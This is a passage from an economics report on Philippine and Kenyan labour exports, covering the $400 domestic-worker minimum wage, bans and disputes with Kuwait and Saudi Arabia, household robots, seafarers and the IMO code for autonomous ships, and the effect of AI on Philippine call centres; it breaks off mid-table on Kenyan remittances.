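The last column is the product of the other two. Where 100 women would have left before the rule, about 55 left after it, and although each earned more, together they earned less. The paper mistakenly gives the fall in hiring as 54.6 and 56.8 per cent, which are the shares of hiring that remained. Its estimates are in logarithms, and exp(−0.605) = 0.546.

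The size of the fall is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 12 to 63 per cent for the comparison with other jobs, and it includes zero for the comparison with better-paying places. Some women may also have left under another job title to get around the rule, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

The pay figures come from contracts, and some employers pay less than the contract states. McKenzie and colleagues respond that if all employers had done this, hiring would not have fallen. That is a good argument that the rule affected some employers, but it doesn't show that every woman who left received $400.

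A fall of almost half is much larger than most minimum wage studies find. The increase was unusually large and applied only to Filipinos, so employers could avoid it by hiring other workers. Newspapers in Qatar and the UAE reported that recruiters were looking for workers in Bosnia, Morocco and Sudan. But if employers had seen no difference between Filipinos and other workers, they would have stopped hiring Filipinos altogether. About half of them evidently thought that English, training and a good reputation were worth the extra money.

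The rule therefore left fewer women with jobs abroad but made those women better off. It may also have kept out the worst employers, though the study couldn't measure this. The government left the minimum at $400 for almost two decades, while American prices rose by about 60 per cent. In 2025 it announced an increase to $500, which is worth a little over $300 in 2006 money.

### The disputes with Kuwait

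In January 2018 the Philippines suspended departures to Kuwait while it investigated the deaths of seven domestic workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kuwait/Philippines* (2018). The next month, police found the body of another domestic worker, Joanna Demafelis, in a freezer in an abandoned flat, where it had been for more than a year. On 12 February the Philippine labour department banned all new workers from going to Kuwait, according to Weiner's *Kuwait's Foreign Labor Quandary* (2018). President Rodrigo Duterte also arranged free flights for Filipinos who wanted to come home.

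About 262,000 Filipinos were living in Kuwait in 2018, nearly 60 per cent of them domestic workers, according to Arab News' *Philippines lifts ban for Kuwait-bound workers* (2018). In April a video appeared of Philippine embassy staff helping women escape from their employers' homes. Kuwait expelled the ambassador and detained some of the staff, and Duterte declared the ban on workers going to Kuwait permanent. Less than two weeks later the two governments signed an agreement, and on 16 May the Philippines lifted the ban.

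The agreement prohibited employers from taking workers' passports and phones, and Kuwait promised a hotline and a police unit for complaints. Renewing a contract would now require approval from the Philippine labour office. A 2015 Kuwaiti law had already barred employers from keeping a domestic worker's passport without her consent. Departures of domestic workers resumed under the Philippine government's *Guidelines on the Resumption of the Deployment of Domestic Workers to Kuwait* (2018).

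Malit and Tsourapas (*Weapons of the Weak*, 2021) treat the dispute as a success for the weaker country. They distinguish between restricting departures and bringing home workers who are already abroad, and expect the second to work better because it harms the destination more. Either works only if the destination can't replace the workers, which they propose to judge by the sending country's share of a sector's workforce. Their other case is the UAE, to which the Philippines restricted departures of domestic workers from 2014, after the UAE stopped embassies from checking contracts.

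Kuwait doesn't look especially vulnerable by that test. It had more than 660,000 foreign domestic workers, roughly a quarter of them Filipino. It may have given way mainly because Manila's demands were easy to accept. The dispute with the UAE lasted until 2021, and until then many Filipinas went there on visit visas and found work anyway, as Human Rights Watch had warned would happen under bans.

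The agreement also did not end the killings. In December 2019 a Kuwaiti employer killed Jeanelyn Villavende, and the Philippines imposed another ban in January 2020. It lifted the ban within weeks, when Kuwait accepted a standard contract. According to *The Philippines lifts deployment ban on domestic workers to Kuwait* (2020), it was unclear how the contract's terms differed from those of 2018. A Kuwaiti court later sentenced the employer to death.

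In January 2023 Jullebee Ranara, a Filipino domestic worker in Kuwait, was murdered by a 17-year-old member of her employer's household. The next month the Philippines stopped women without experience abroad from taking domestic jobs in Kuwait. This time Kuwait retaliated, and in May it stopped issuing new visas to Filipinos in any occupation, including nurses and technicians. Its complaints included the shelters that the Philippine embassy ran for runaway workers.

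Kuwait's counter-ban lasted about 13 months. In the *Joint Statement on the Resumption of the Recruitment of Filipino Workers Abroad* (Philippine Embassy in Kuwait, 2024), Kuwait agreed in June 2024 to lift it, and the Philippines agreed to let domestic workers go again if they had already worked abroad. The Philippine ambassador said that talks on outstanding labour issues would follow (The National, 2024). The joint statement reaffirmed the 2018 agreement and set up a working group but contained no new promises about pay or protection.

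Manila kept its rule about experience but gained little from the dispute. It could hold out because only about 3 per cent of the Philippines' remittances came from Kuwait, and most Filipinos there kept their jobs throughout.

### Cheaper workers from other countries

Saudi Arabia shows how employers can turn to rival sending countries. In July 2011, after disputes with the Philippines over the $400 minimum wage and with Indonesia over the beheading of an Indonesian maid, it stopped issuing permits to domestic workers from both countries. Recruiters turned to Ethiopia, and well over 100,000 Ethiopian workers a year began leaving for the Gulf. Late in 2012 Saudi Arabia readmitted Filipinos and accepted the $400 minimum, but by then Saudi families had learned that they could manage without new Filipino workers for more than a year.

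Other sending countries have also tried bans, but at different times, so employers could recruit from another country whenever one withdrew. Ethiopia banned its citizens from taking jobs in the Gulf in 2013 and lifted the ban in 2018. In 2015, Indonesia banned its citizens from domestic work in 21 countries, most of them in the Middle East. In 2023, Ethiopia was advertising for as many as 500,000 women to work in Saudi Arabia. The governments that supplied workers to South Africa's mines also struggled to act together, even after forming a commission to do so.

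Saudi employers have recently paid Kenyan domestic workers about 900 riyals ($240) a month and Filipinos 1,500 ($400). Recruiting Filipinos also costs more. In late 2023 Saudi Arabia capped recruitment charges at 14,700 riyals for a worker from the Philippines, 9,000 for one from Kenya and 5,900 for one from Ethiopia.

Hong Kong sets one minimum wage for foreign domestic workers of every nationality, HK$5,100 a month (about $654) from September 2025, so Indonesians can't legally undercut Filipinos. A similar rule in the Gulf would probably do more for Filipinas than another agreement about passports, though Kenya and Ethiopia might oppose it, since their workers' low pay is their main advantage.

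### Robots in the home

People have bought tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners, with no obvious effect on demand for live-in workers, who spend most of their time on other tasks. Replacing such a worker would take a machine that can cook, do laundry, clean a bathroom and look after a child.

Companies have started to sell robots meant to do some domestic work. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries in the United States in 2026. If NEO didn't know how to do a chore, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee steered it remotely. When a journalist tried one shortly before the launch, an operator controlled it throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Much of the early demand may come from outside the home, since 1X agreed in December 2025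 to supply up to 10,000 robots to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, mainly for factories and warehouses.

The software has improved quickly. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training, though it made many mistakes. Robots learn housework from examples, and companies now pay people to film themselves doing it. Arab News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes a woman in southern India who slices mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head and earns just over $2 for each hour of video. Thousands of Indians do similar work.

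A domestic worker in the Gulf who earns $400 a month for 60 hours a week makes about $1.54 an hour, plus food and lodging. Filming housework can therefore pay more per hour than doing it for a family in Riyadh, if an hour of video takes no more than an hour to film. The video is also cheap for the companies, which could buy 100,000 hours by paying the people filming a little over $200,000.

#### When would the robot be cheaper?

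The table estimates what an employer spends each month. The Saudi recruitment figures are the 2023 caps spread over a two-year contract. The other recruitment figure and the costs of food, insurance and flights are rough guesses.

| | Filipina in Saudi Arabia | Kenyan in Saudi Arabia | Ethiopian in Saudi Arabia | Any nationality in Hong Kong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage | $400 | $240 | $267 | $654 |
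| Recruitment | $163 | $100 | $66 | $60 |
| Food, insurance, flights | $150 | $150 | $150 | $190 |
| Total | $713 | $490 | $483 | $904 |

At $499 a month, the robot already costs less than employing a Filipina in either place and about the same as employing a Kenyan in Saudi Arabia. Someone who buys it for $20,000 and keeps it for five years pays about $333 a month before repairs. The main obstacle now is that the robot can't yet do the job, rather than its price. If a person has to step in often, the company must also pay that person.

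The cheapest alternative (*m* in the earlier bargaining formula) for a Saudi family that employs a Filipina domestic worker is a Kenyan or Ethiopian worker. A robot would lower *m* only if it did everything that worker does for less than about $480 a month, or did it better. If it could clean but not look after a baby, the family would still need a person and would have little reason to rent the robot too.

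Hong Kong's minimum wage keeps Indonesian workers from undercutting Filipinas, so families there have no cheaper worker to hire. But it also makes Filipinas easier for a robot to undercut, so robots could matter sooner. A family that replaced its domestic worker with a robot rented for $499 a month would have about $400 a month left over, enough for roughly 33 hours of a local cleaner's or babysitter's time at $12 an hour. Once a robot can reliably do laundry and dishes, a childless couple in a small flat might manage on that and would get their spare room back, but a family with a toddler or a frail grandparent would need more help.

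Some Hong Kong households could plausibly reach that point around the end of this decade. Replacing a live-in worker who looks after small children in the Gulf will probably take much longer, because parents have to trust the machine as well as pay for it. Predictions about household robots have often been wrong, but AI has lately progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so both changes could come earlier or later than this.

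Before then, robots could increase what Filipinas earn relative to other domestic workers. If machines did the cleaning and laundry, families would mostly be paying for childcare, where Filipinas' English and training matter more. But translation apps and AI tutors could reduce this advantage. A mother who can talk to an Ethiopian nanny through her phone, and whose child practises English with a chatbot, has less reason to pay the extra $220 or so to hire a Filipina.

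### Filipino crews

The Philippines supplies more seafarers than any other country. The *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), published by the shipowners' associations BIMCO and ICS, puts the number at 460,147, or 18 per cent of the world's qualified seafarers. About 203,000 are officers, who run the ship and its engines, and 257,000 are ratings, the ordinary crew. Worldwide, there is a shortage of about 39,000 officers and a surplus of about 57,000 ratings, so Filipino officers are in a stronger bargaining position than Filipino ratings.

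Seafarers are the only workers with a recognised global minimum wage, which dates from 1958. Unions and shipowners negotiate it through the ILO. The minimum for an able seafarer, an experienced deck hand, is $690 a month in 2026 and will rise to $704 in 2027 and $715 in 2028, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's *Agreement Reached on New Global Minimum Wage for Seafarers*. The previous figure was $673, according to the Filipino seafarers' union AMOSUP. These are basic wages, excluding overtime and paid leave.

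Governments are not strictly bound to enforce the figure, but many union contracts use it as a starting point. The figure applies to every nationality, so a shipowner can't save on basic pay by replacing a Filipino with an Indian, as a Saudi family can by replacing a Filipina with a Kenyan. The Philippines' standard contract also requires Filipino seafarers to send home at least 80 per cent of their basic wage.

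A common minimum wage has not stopped competition for jobs. India's share of the world's seafarers rose from 5.2 per cent in 2015 to 12.2 per cent in 2026, according to News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026). BIMCO and ICS changed their methods between those years and warn that the estimates are not directly comparable, so the real rise may be smaller.

#### Smaller crews

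Cargo ship crews shrank long before anyone proposed ships without people. A typical cargo ship in the 1950s had a crew of about 40. Engine rooms that could run unattended at night, containers and better navigation equipment cut that roughly in half, while ships grew much larger. The Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, can carry about 20,000 containers and had a crew of 25.

Filipinos gained jobs during this period because owners were also replacing their European and Japanese crews. An owner who registered a ship in Panama or Liberia could hire crew of any nationality, and Filipinos cost much less to employ. World seaborne trade also grew more than fourfold after 1970, which created jobs faster than smaller crews removed them.

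Demand for seafarers is still rising. BIMCO and ICS estimate that the world's 85,148 merchant ships need 2.55 million seafarers, or about 30 per ship, counting those on leave. They expect demand to grow by 7 per cent by 2030. Owners would cancel out that growth if they cut about one job in sixteen, or little more than one person on a ship with 20 aboard. A camera system that replaced a lookout could therefore affect the Philippines well before ships sail without crews.

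Crewless ships have arrived more slowly than their builders hoped. The Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship in Norway, started commercial service in 2022. Its owner planned to remove the crew within about two years, but the ship still had people on board after that. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project has been running trials with four vessels and two remote control centres.

Crewless ships are most likely to spread first on short coastal routes, where ships are small, so wages make up more of the cost, and a technician can reach a broken engine in a few hours. Most Filipino seafarers work on longer voyages. On a large bulk carrier, the crew costs very roughly $3,000 a day, a modest part of the total cost including the ship and fuel, and a mid-ocean breakdown with nobody aboard could cost far more than a year's wages. Cruise ships, which account for nearly a fifth of the demand for seafarers,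 need people to serve the passengers.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first code for ships that can operate with little or no crew. The code applies to large cargo ships on international voyages, from automated ships with a crew aboard to ships that sail themselves. It took effect on 1 July 2026 on a voluntary basis for at least two years (IMO, 2026). The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of an advanced draft, notes that remotely controlled or autonomous ships fall under the code even when they carry people.

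Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, crew members on board or ashore must be able to understand what the system is doing and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). For a sending country, it matters who the crew members ashore will be.

Under IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, may choose whether to apply the international training standards for seafarers to staff in a remote control centre. It may also treat the centre as directly connected to the ship's bridge, which could let an officer ashore count as keeping watch. If flag states required these staff to hold seafarers' certificates, the Philippines' 203,000 officers would be obvious candidates for the new jobs. If they didn't, owners could hire software technicians near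 head office.

The committee aims to adopt a mandatory version in 2030, for entry into force in 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, governments will collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code, and the committee was due to start planning that work in December 2026. One view it recorded was that the work should consider the effects on countries that supply seafarers. The Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other jobs for seafarers from developing countries.

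#### What the Philippines' vote is worth

The Philippines has one vote in the International Maritime Organization (IMO), like each of the other 175 member states. Members usually decide by consensus, but if it came to a formal vote, the rules would make a mandatory code for autonomous ships hard to block. IMO plans to make the code binding through SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. An amendment to SOLAS needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. It then takes effect automatically unless objections come from more than a third of all parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

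If 120 countries voted, 41 could block the amendment. The five largest suppliers of seafarers (the Philippines, India, China, Russia and Indonesia) provide 56 per cent of the world's crews but have only five votes. They also want different things. Russia told the committee about its experience with autonomous ships under its own flag, and China drafted the certificates on which the committee based its own.

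Countries that register ships have more power than countries that supply crews because tonnage counts in decisions on amendments. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register roughly 45 per cent of the world's tonnage, and with Singapore they could block an amendment on their own. Those countries earn money from shipowners, who would be among those to gain most from smaller crews.

The Philippines would probably do better to influence the details of the code than to oppose it. A requirement that remote operators hold seafarers' certificates would appeal to unions, to other crew-supplying countries and to anyone worried about safety. It would also carry a risk for the Philippines, because other governments can refuse to recognise its certificates. European inspectors criticised Philippine maritime training for years, and the European Union threatened to stop recognising Filipino certificates,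 which put about 50,000 jobs on European ships in doubt. It dropped the threat in March 2023.

### A ban compared with a vote

Manila can ban the deployment of workers quickly and without other countries' support. In 2018 it took three months to get an agreement from Kuwait, whereas the International Maritime Organization took up autonomous ships in 2017 and needed nine years to produce a voluntary code. But Kuwait's promises covered only Filipinos, so each one gave employers a small extra reason to hire workers of other nationalities. An international rule takes much longer to win and requires dozens of allies, but the Philippines' competitors have to follow it too.

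The Philippines can also ban its seafarers from taking certain jobs. In 2024, after Houthi attacks in the Red Sea had killed Filipino sailors, it barred its seafarers from joining the ships of companies whose vessels the Houthis had attacked. Shipowners can't quickly replace Filipinos, who make up a fifth of the world's officers, when officers are already scarce. But the fewer crew a ship needs, the easier it would be for owners to sail without Filipinos.

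A robot that could run a household would weaken any future Philippine ban on sending domestic workers abroad, and nothing Manila negotiates with Kuwait is likely to stop Kuwaiti families from buying one. In the IMO, however, the Philippines can vote on the rules for automated ships, including how many people must supervise them and what qualifications those people need. That vote keeps its value as the technology improves, although a country can still let crewless ships operate in its own waters without asking the IMO.

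The new jobs could also be in the Philippines. Workers in Manila already supervise robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores, and take over when a robot drops something. They earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, less than the minimum wage for a Filipina who cleans houses in Saudi Arabia. A Filipino officer who monitored ships by satellite would presumably earn much more, but it isn't clear that he would still count as a seafarer and so be covered by the global minimum wage for seafarers.

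## Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippines has an industry that sells labour abroad without workers leaving the country. Filipinos supervise Japanese shelf-stocking robots from Manila, answer phones for American banks, turn patients' records into insurance bills and do the accounts of foreign companies. Economists class this work as trade in services rather than migration, but it affects migrants' bargaining power. A Filipino with a decent office job at home has less reason to accept a poor job abroad, and the industry's dollar earnings make the country less dependent on remittances. AI can already do some of this office work, whereas robots still do little of what domestic workers do.

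### Jobs and dollars

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to the economist JC Punongbayan's Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Call centres and related back-office work account for 1.68 million of those jobs. Filipinos abroad sent home $35.6 billion through banks in 2025. AMRO, a regional body that monitors Asian economies, puts the industry's 2024 revenue at 8.2 per cent of GDP and its workforce at 3.8 per cent of all jobs.

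The Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue in 2024 was $38 billion, more than the remittances sent through banks but about the same as total remittances, which include cash and goods that migrants carried home. Its rank as a source of foreign exchange therefore depends on which remittances are counted. AMRO ranks it second, while *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study, ranks it first.

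Much less of the outsourcing money reaches Filipino families. If 1.9 million workers earn an average of about $500 a month, plus the extra month's pay that Philippine law requires each December, their pay comes to about $12 billion a year, less than a third of revenue. The rest pays for offices, equipment and local suppliers or goes to shareholders, and foreigners own most of the call-centre companies.

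The Philippines has roughly 40 per cent of the world's call-centre workers, compared with 18 per cent of its seafarers. Yet Manila has no leverage in the call-centre sector, because the government doesn't approve the contracts and the employers are mostly multinationals that can route calls to India, Latin America or Africa instead. It should have a lot by the test that Malit and Tsourapas proposed for migrant labour, which is the sending country's share of a sector's workforce.

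### What AI does for a support agent

The best evidence on AI in call centres comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied more than 5,000 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by text chat for an American software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company introduced an assistant, built on an early language model, that read each chat and suggested replies. Some agents got it months before others, so the economists could compare agents with and without it over the same period.

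The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, and the best agents hardly gained. The model had learned from the best agents' chats, so its suggestions gave beginners the wording and solutions that experienced agents used. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

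If the number of issues stays the same, 87 agents with the assistant can do the work of 100 without it. Customers would have to bring 15 per cent more issues for all 100 to keep their jobs, and the study doesn't show whether they did. Its data are also dated, because the agents in 2021 still wrote or approved every reply, whereas current AI systems can resolve many requests without a person.

Philippine call centres earned about $32 billion with 1.6 million workers in 2024, or $20,000 per worker, which is about $11 an hour. If an agent resolves two issues an hour, the client pays roughly $5.50 for each, compared with $17.50 for an American agent who costs $35 an hour. Software companies were already selling AI agents in 2025 for roughly $1 to $2 per resolved issue.

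A client with a million such issues a year would therefore save about $4 million by moving them from Manila to AI, and about $16 million by moving them from Ohio to AI. Connecting the AI to the client's billing and account systems costs much the same in both cases, so low wages partly protect the calls that Manila already handles, just as they partly protect labourers' jobs in the Gulf. But a company that would once have moved its calls from Ohio to Manila may now move them straight to AI. The Philippines would then lose future growth long before it lost existing jobs.

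Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed people at 40 outsourcing firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The call centres were using AI to reset passwords, update customer profiles and check balances, and to write the summary after each call, which saved 30 to 60 seconds. Clients were the main thing slowing adoption, because many had old software and poor data and didn't want to pay for automation with uncertain returns.

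### Hiring and job losses so far

Call centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 per cent. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue across the whole industry grew by 9.2 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2025, while employment grew by 8.2 per cent and 4.4 per cent. These figures don't really support the paper's description of growth without jobs, since revenue per worker rose by about 0.9 per cent in 2023 and 0.6 per cent in 2025, less than American inflation in either year. If AI has made Filipino agents much more productive, clients seem to have received the gain as lower prices.

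Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that by 2024 advertisements for call-centre clerks had fallen to less than half their level in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while advertisements for shop assistants had risen. Yet the industry's workforce grew throughout this period. One possible reason is that most hiring replaces people who have left, so firms advertise less when fewer people leave. With 1.6 million workers, firms need 480,000 recruits a year to keep the workforce the same size if 30 per cent leave, but 320,000 if 20 per cent leave. Recruitment may also have been unusually high in late 2022, which would exaggerate the fall. The fall in advertisements is therefore some evidence that it has become harder to get into the industry, but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

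In an industry survey from 2024, 8 per cent of firms said AI had reduced jobs and 13 per cent said it had added them. These are shares of firms, not workers, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh many small firms' gains.

Some losses of work may not show up in employment figures, because Philippine law lets employers put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, without work or pay but still on the payroll. Workers' groups accuse the American company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people, and Wipro, an Indian company, did it to about 400 in Cebu. The reported causes were a lost client at TTEC and alleged poor performance at Wipro, so neither case clearly involves AI. But a union official told Guanzon (2026), in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, that the union had documented cases elsewhere in which plans to introduce AI led to floating status.

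Young people would probably lose out first. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The study is descriptive, so it doesn't establish that AI was the cause. Nobody has published comparable figures by age for Philippine outsourcing, according to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*.

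#### Forecasts

Call-centre firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that they planned to cut their simplest jobs by up to 10 per cent in 2025, and some firms that code medical records expected to cut staff by 15 per cent unless they won new clients. Call-centre employment still grew that year, so new work must have outweighed any cuts.

Some firms expected AI to take over half of all simple calls within three years. If half of an agent's calls are simple and take 15 minutes each, and the other half take 45, simple calls fill a quarter of the agent's time. Automating half of them would remove an eighth of the work over three years, or about 4 per cent a year, which would roughly cancel out growth at the 2025 rate.

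In July 2026 the industry association, IBPAP, cut its targets for 2028. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives the new revenue range.

| | Jobs | Revenue | Revenue per job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, actual | 1.90m | $40.0bn | $21,100 |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | 2.50m | $59.0bn | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low forecast | 1.85m | $43.3bn | $23,400 |
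| 2028, new high forecast | 2.14m | $50.5bn | $23,600 |

Revenue per job in 2028 is almost the same in all three forecasts, including the one made before ChatGPT. IBPAP has therefore assumed that the industry will win less business than it expected in 2022, not that AI will increase revenue per worker beyond what it expected then. AI could still explain the lost business if clients automate the work themselves, but so could American politics or an overambitious original target, which would have required jobs to grow by 9.6 per cent a year.

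The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* also estimates what AI could do rather than counting lost jobs. It puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in developing economies at high risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich ones, according to Manila Bulletin's *World Bank* (2026). It estimates that AI could make workers substantially more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies. The average for developing economies includes many farmers and market traders, but the report lists the Philippines among the countries most exposed to generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, finds that outsourcing has the highest proportion of jobs at risk of any Philippine industry.

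### A worse fallback at home

If outsourcing firms hire fewer people, the amount a Filipino can expect to earn by staying (*h*) falls, even if nobody loses a job. In an invented example with 60 pesos to the dollar, a young graduate has a 60 per cent chance of a call-centre job at 24,000 pesos ($400) a month and would otherwise earn 15,000 pesos ($250) in a shop, so expected earnings at home are $340. An employer abroad would have to pay $700 for the next best alternative, and the two sides split the gap between $340 and $700 equally (*b* = 0.5).

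| | Chance of a call-centre job | Expected home earnings (h) | Wage abroad (w) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring is strong | 60% | $340 | $520 |
| Hiring slows | 20% | $280 | $490 |
| Hiring slows and the peso falls to 70 per dollar | 20% | $240 | $470 |
| The same, and b falls to 0.3 | 20% | $240 | $378 |

The third row includes a weaker peso, because a country that exports less tends to have a weaker currency. This lowers home earnings in dollars for everyone, including people who would never have worked in a call centre. It also makes going abroad more attractive. The wage abroad falls from $520 to $470 but rises in pesos from 31,200 to 32,900, so more people would apply.

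With these numbers, the fall in home earnings lowers pay abroad by about a tenth. The fall in b represents a government or a worker no longer being able to wait for a better offer. It lowers pay more, though its size is a guess.

This argument is weakest for domestic workers, because the minimum wage supports their pay and the queue for their jobs is already long. If AI displaced 500,000 call-centre workers and all of them wanted to leave, they would add only about 2 per cent to the roughly 26 million adults who wanted temporary work abroad in 2010. Call centres hire only about 15 per cent of applicants, so many domestic workers probably never had the option of working in one.

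The argument that outsourcing jobs help Filipinos refuse bad contracts abroad is more convincing for nurses than for other workers. Health outsourcing employs about 190,000 Filipinos, some of them nurses who arrange appointments and follow-up care for American patients from Manila or Cebu. Filipino-trained nurses make up a third of all foreign-born registered nurses in the United States, so American hospitals clearly want them, and a nurse with a good remote job can turn down a bad contract and wait for a better one. If AI took over the remote work, more nurses would have to take the first offer.

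AI could weaken the bargaining position of Filipino office workers abroad both at home and in the host country, because it can replace a clerk in Manila as well as one in Dubai. If the Dubai employer's alternative in the third row fell from $700 to $600, the wage would drop from $470 to $420. Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026) reports that the economist Elizabeth King has pointed out that clerical jobs, in which the Philippines has been investing, are the most vulnerable to AI.

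### What the state could still risk

A smaller outsourcing industry would leave the government more reliant on remittances. In 2025 the two together brought in about $75.6 billion, 47 per cent of it from remittances. If outsourcing revenue fell by 30 per cent and remittances stayed the same, the total would fall to $63.6 billion and the remittance share would rise to 56 per cent.

The fall in outsourcing income wouldn't by itself stop Manila from banning workers from going to a single country. Saudi Arabia provides about $2.3 billion, or 3.0 per cent of remittances and outsourcing income combined, and its share would rise to 3.6 per cent after the fall. A ban on new recruits would put only a fraction of that money at risk in its first year.

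The bigger problem would be political resistance to a ban. The $400 minimum wage provoked similar resistance, and a ban would provoke more if hundreds of thousands of young people had just lost their best chance of a job at home. Employers abroad would know this and expect Manila to back down, so threatening a ban would give it little leverage.

The Philippines is most exposed to the United States, which is home to nearly three-quarters of the call centres' clients and is also the largest recorded source of remittances. US policy could cut outsourcing income even without AI. Congress is considering a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the US telecommunications regulator has proposed measures to bring calls back to the United States. Punongbayan thinks clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. The restrictions could also speed up automation, because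 American wages are so much higher that some of the calls leaving the Philippines would presumably go to AI.

### Does AI close a route to growth?

Many poor countries have hoped to follow the Philippines and India by selling services over the internet. A call centre needs educated young people and a good connection but no port or steel industry, and the work can become more skilled over time. One argument that AI closes this route is that an AI agent costs a client about the same wherever the work used to be done, so a country whose main attraction is cheap labour loses that advantage for every task AI can do.

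AI also takes over simple tasks first, and countries new to the industry start with those tasks. The Philippines has 40 years of experience, large employers and some clients who trust it with fraud cases and complaints. Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite forecasts that Africa's outsourcing industry could add up to 1.5 million jobs in five years, but most of those jobs don't exist yet, which makes them less secure than Manila's. Accent-neutralising software, which several companies sell, could help newcomers because it erodes the Philippines' advantage in spoken English and makes it easier for cheaper countries to compete for the remaining calls.

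How fast Philippine call centres lose work depends on how quickly companies in America and Europe adopt AI. *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* describes a World Bank study of 25 countries, which found that workers in poorer countries are less exposed to AI, partly because more of them do manual work and partly because many lack electricity or the internet. These factors may slow AI's effects on farmers and mechanics, but they don't apply to call centres, whose staff do desk work and are already online.

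Another reply is that cheaper service could increase demand. Small firms that couldn't afford phone support might start to offer it. Some companies are expanding in the Philippines. Concentrix expects a new site in Quezon City to create 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare plans to double its Philippine staff to 5,000.

Contracts also affect whether a call centre gains from automation. A call centre that charges $11 an hour earns $550 for resolving 100 issues at two an hour. If AI makes its agents 15 per cent faster, it earns only $478 for the same work. If it charges $5.50 per resolved issue instead, it still earns $550 and can use the saving to cut prices or buy better software. According to Ammachchi, clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours, which gives the firms a reason to automate but doesn't oblige them to keep the staff.

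*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models when buying foreign AI agents makes a country poorer. It assumes that wages have already fallen as far as workers will accept, so people whom AI displaces stop working. Using AI in local services then always lowers national income, because money that used to go to local workers goes abroad. Exporters can offset this loss by producing and selling more. With Brazilian data, the model implies that further use of AI by exporters raises real national output, after paying for the agents, only if an agent costs less than about 66 per cent of what a person costs for the same task. The threshold for local services is about 15 per cent. At those rates, an agent doing a task that costs $5 by hand would have to cost less than about $3.30 in a call centre that serves Americans, or 75 cents in one that serves a Manila bank.

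At the prices software companies were charging in 2025, Philippine exporters would pass that test but local firms would not. However, the model assumes that exporters can sell any amount at the world price. That is reasonable for a small exporter but doubtful for a country with 40 per cent of the world's call-centre workers, because its expansion would push the price down. The model also assumes that the exporter buys the AI. If an American bank buys it directly, the Philippines loses the contract and gets none of the saving. Some call-centre companies are trying to prevent this by advising their clients on AI and building the systems for them. Bjurman Bergman and Wang warn that much of the software work may go to established hubs such as India, so the Philippines could lose most of the income even if a company keeps its client.

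## Kenyan workers abroad and online

Like the Philippines, Kenya exports labour both by sending workers abroad and through online work. It entered both markets later, and its workers earn less in each. Its government has put more effort into increasing the number of jobs than into improving their terms.

### Where the money comes from

Kenyans abroad sent home $5.04 billion through formal channels in 2025, 1.9 per cent more than in 2024, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Monetary Policy Committee Meeting Background Data August 2026* (2026). Business Daily's *Diaspora remittances record softest growth in 15 years* calls this the slowest growth since the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. In the first half of 2026 remittances fell 3 per cent. The central bank first forecast $5.42 billion for the full year, Khusoko (2026) reports, but by August it had lowered the forecast to $5.07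 billion.

Mutunga (2026), in *Kenya’s remittances hit record high in 2025 despite December dip*, points out that remittances bring Kenya more foreign currency than any of its best-known exports, including tea, coffee and horticulture. In 2025 they equalled 39 per cent of goods exports, which totalled $13.0 billion. However, they are only 3 to 4 per cent of GDP, about the same as in Mexico, and the central bank had $15.2 billion of reserves in August 2026, so a bad year for remittances would not cause a crisis.

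The official remittance total is probably too low. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2025 Remittances Household Survey Report* (2026) notes that bank data largely miss informal transfers and gifts in kind. Xinhua's *Kenya's remittances hit 7.2 bln USD in 2025* gives the survey's total as $7.2 billion for the year to May 2025, of which 91 per cent, or about $6.6 billion, was cash. That is nearly 30 per cent more than the banks recorded over almost the same period.

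The sources of the money are changing quickly. Wanyoike (2026), in *Top diaspora remittances to Kenya [$m]*, gives figures for the first quarter of each year:

| Source | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Change |
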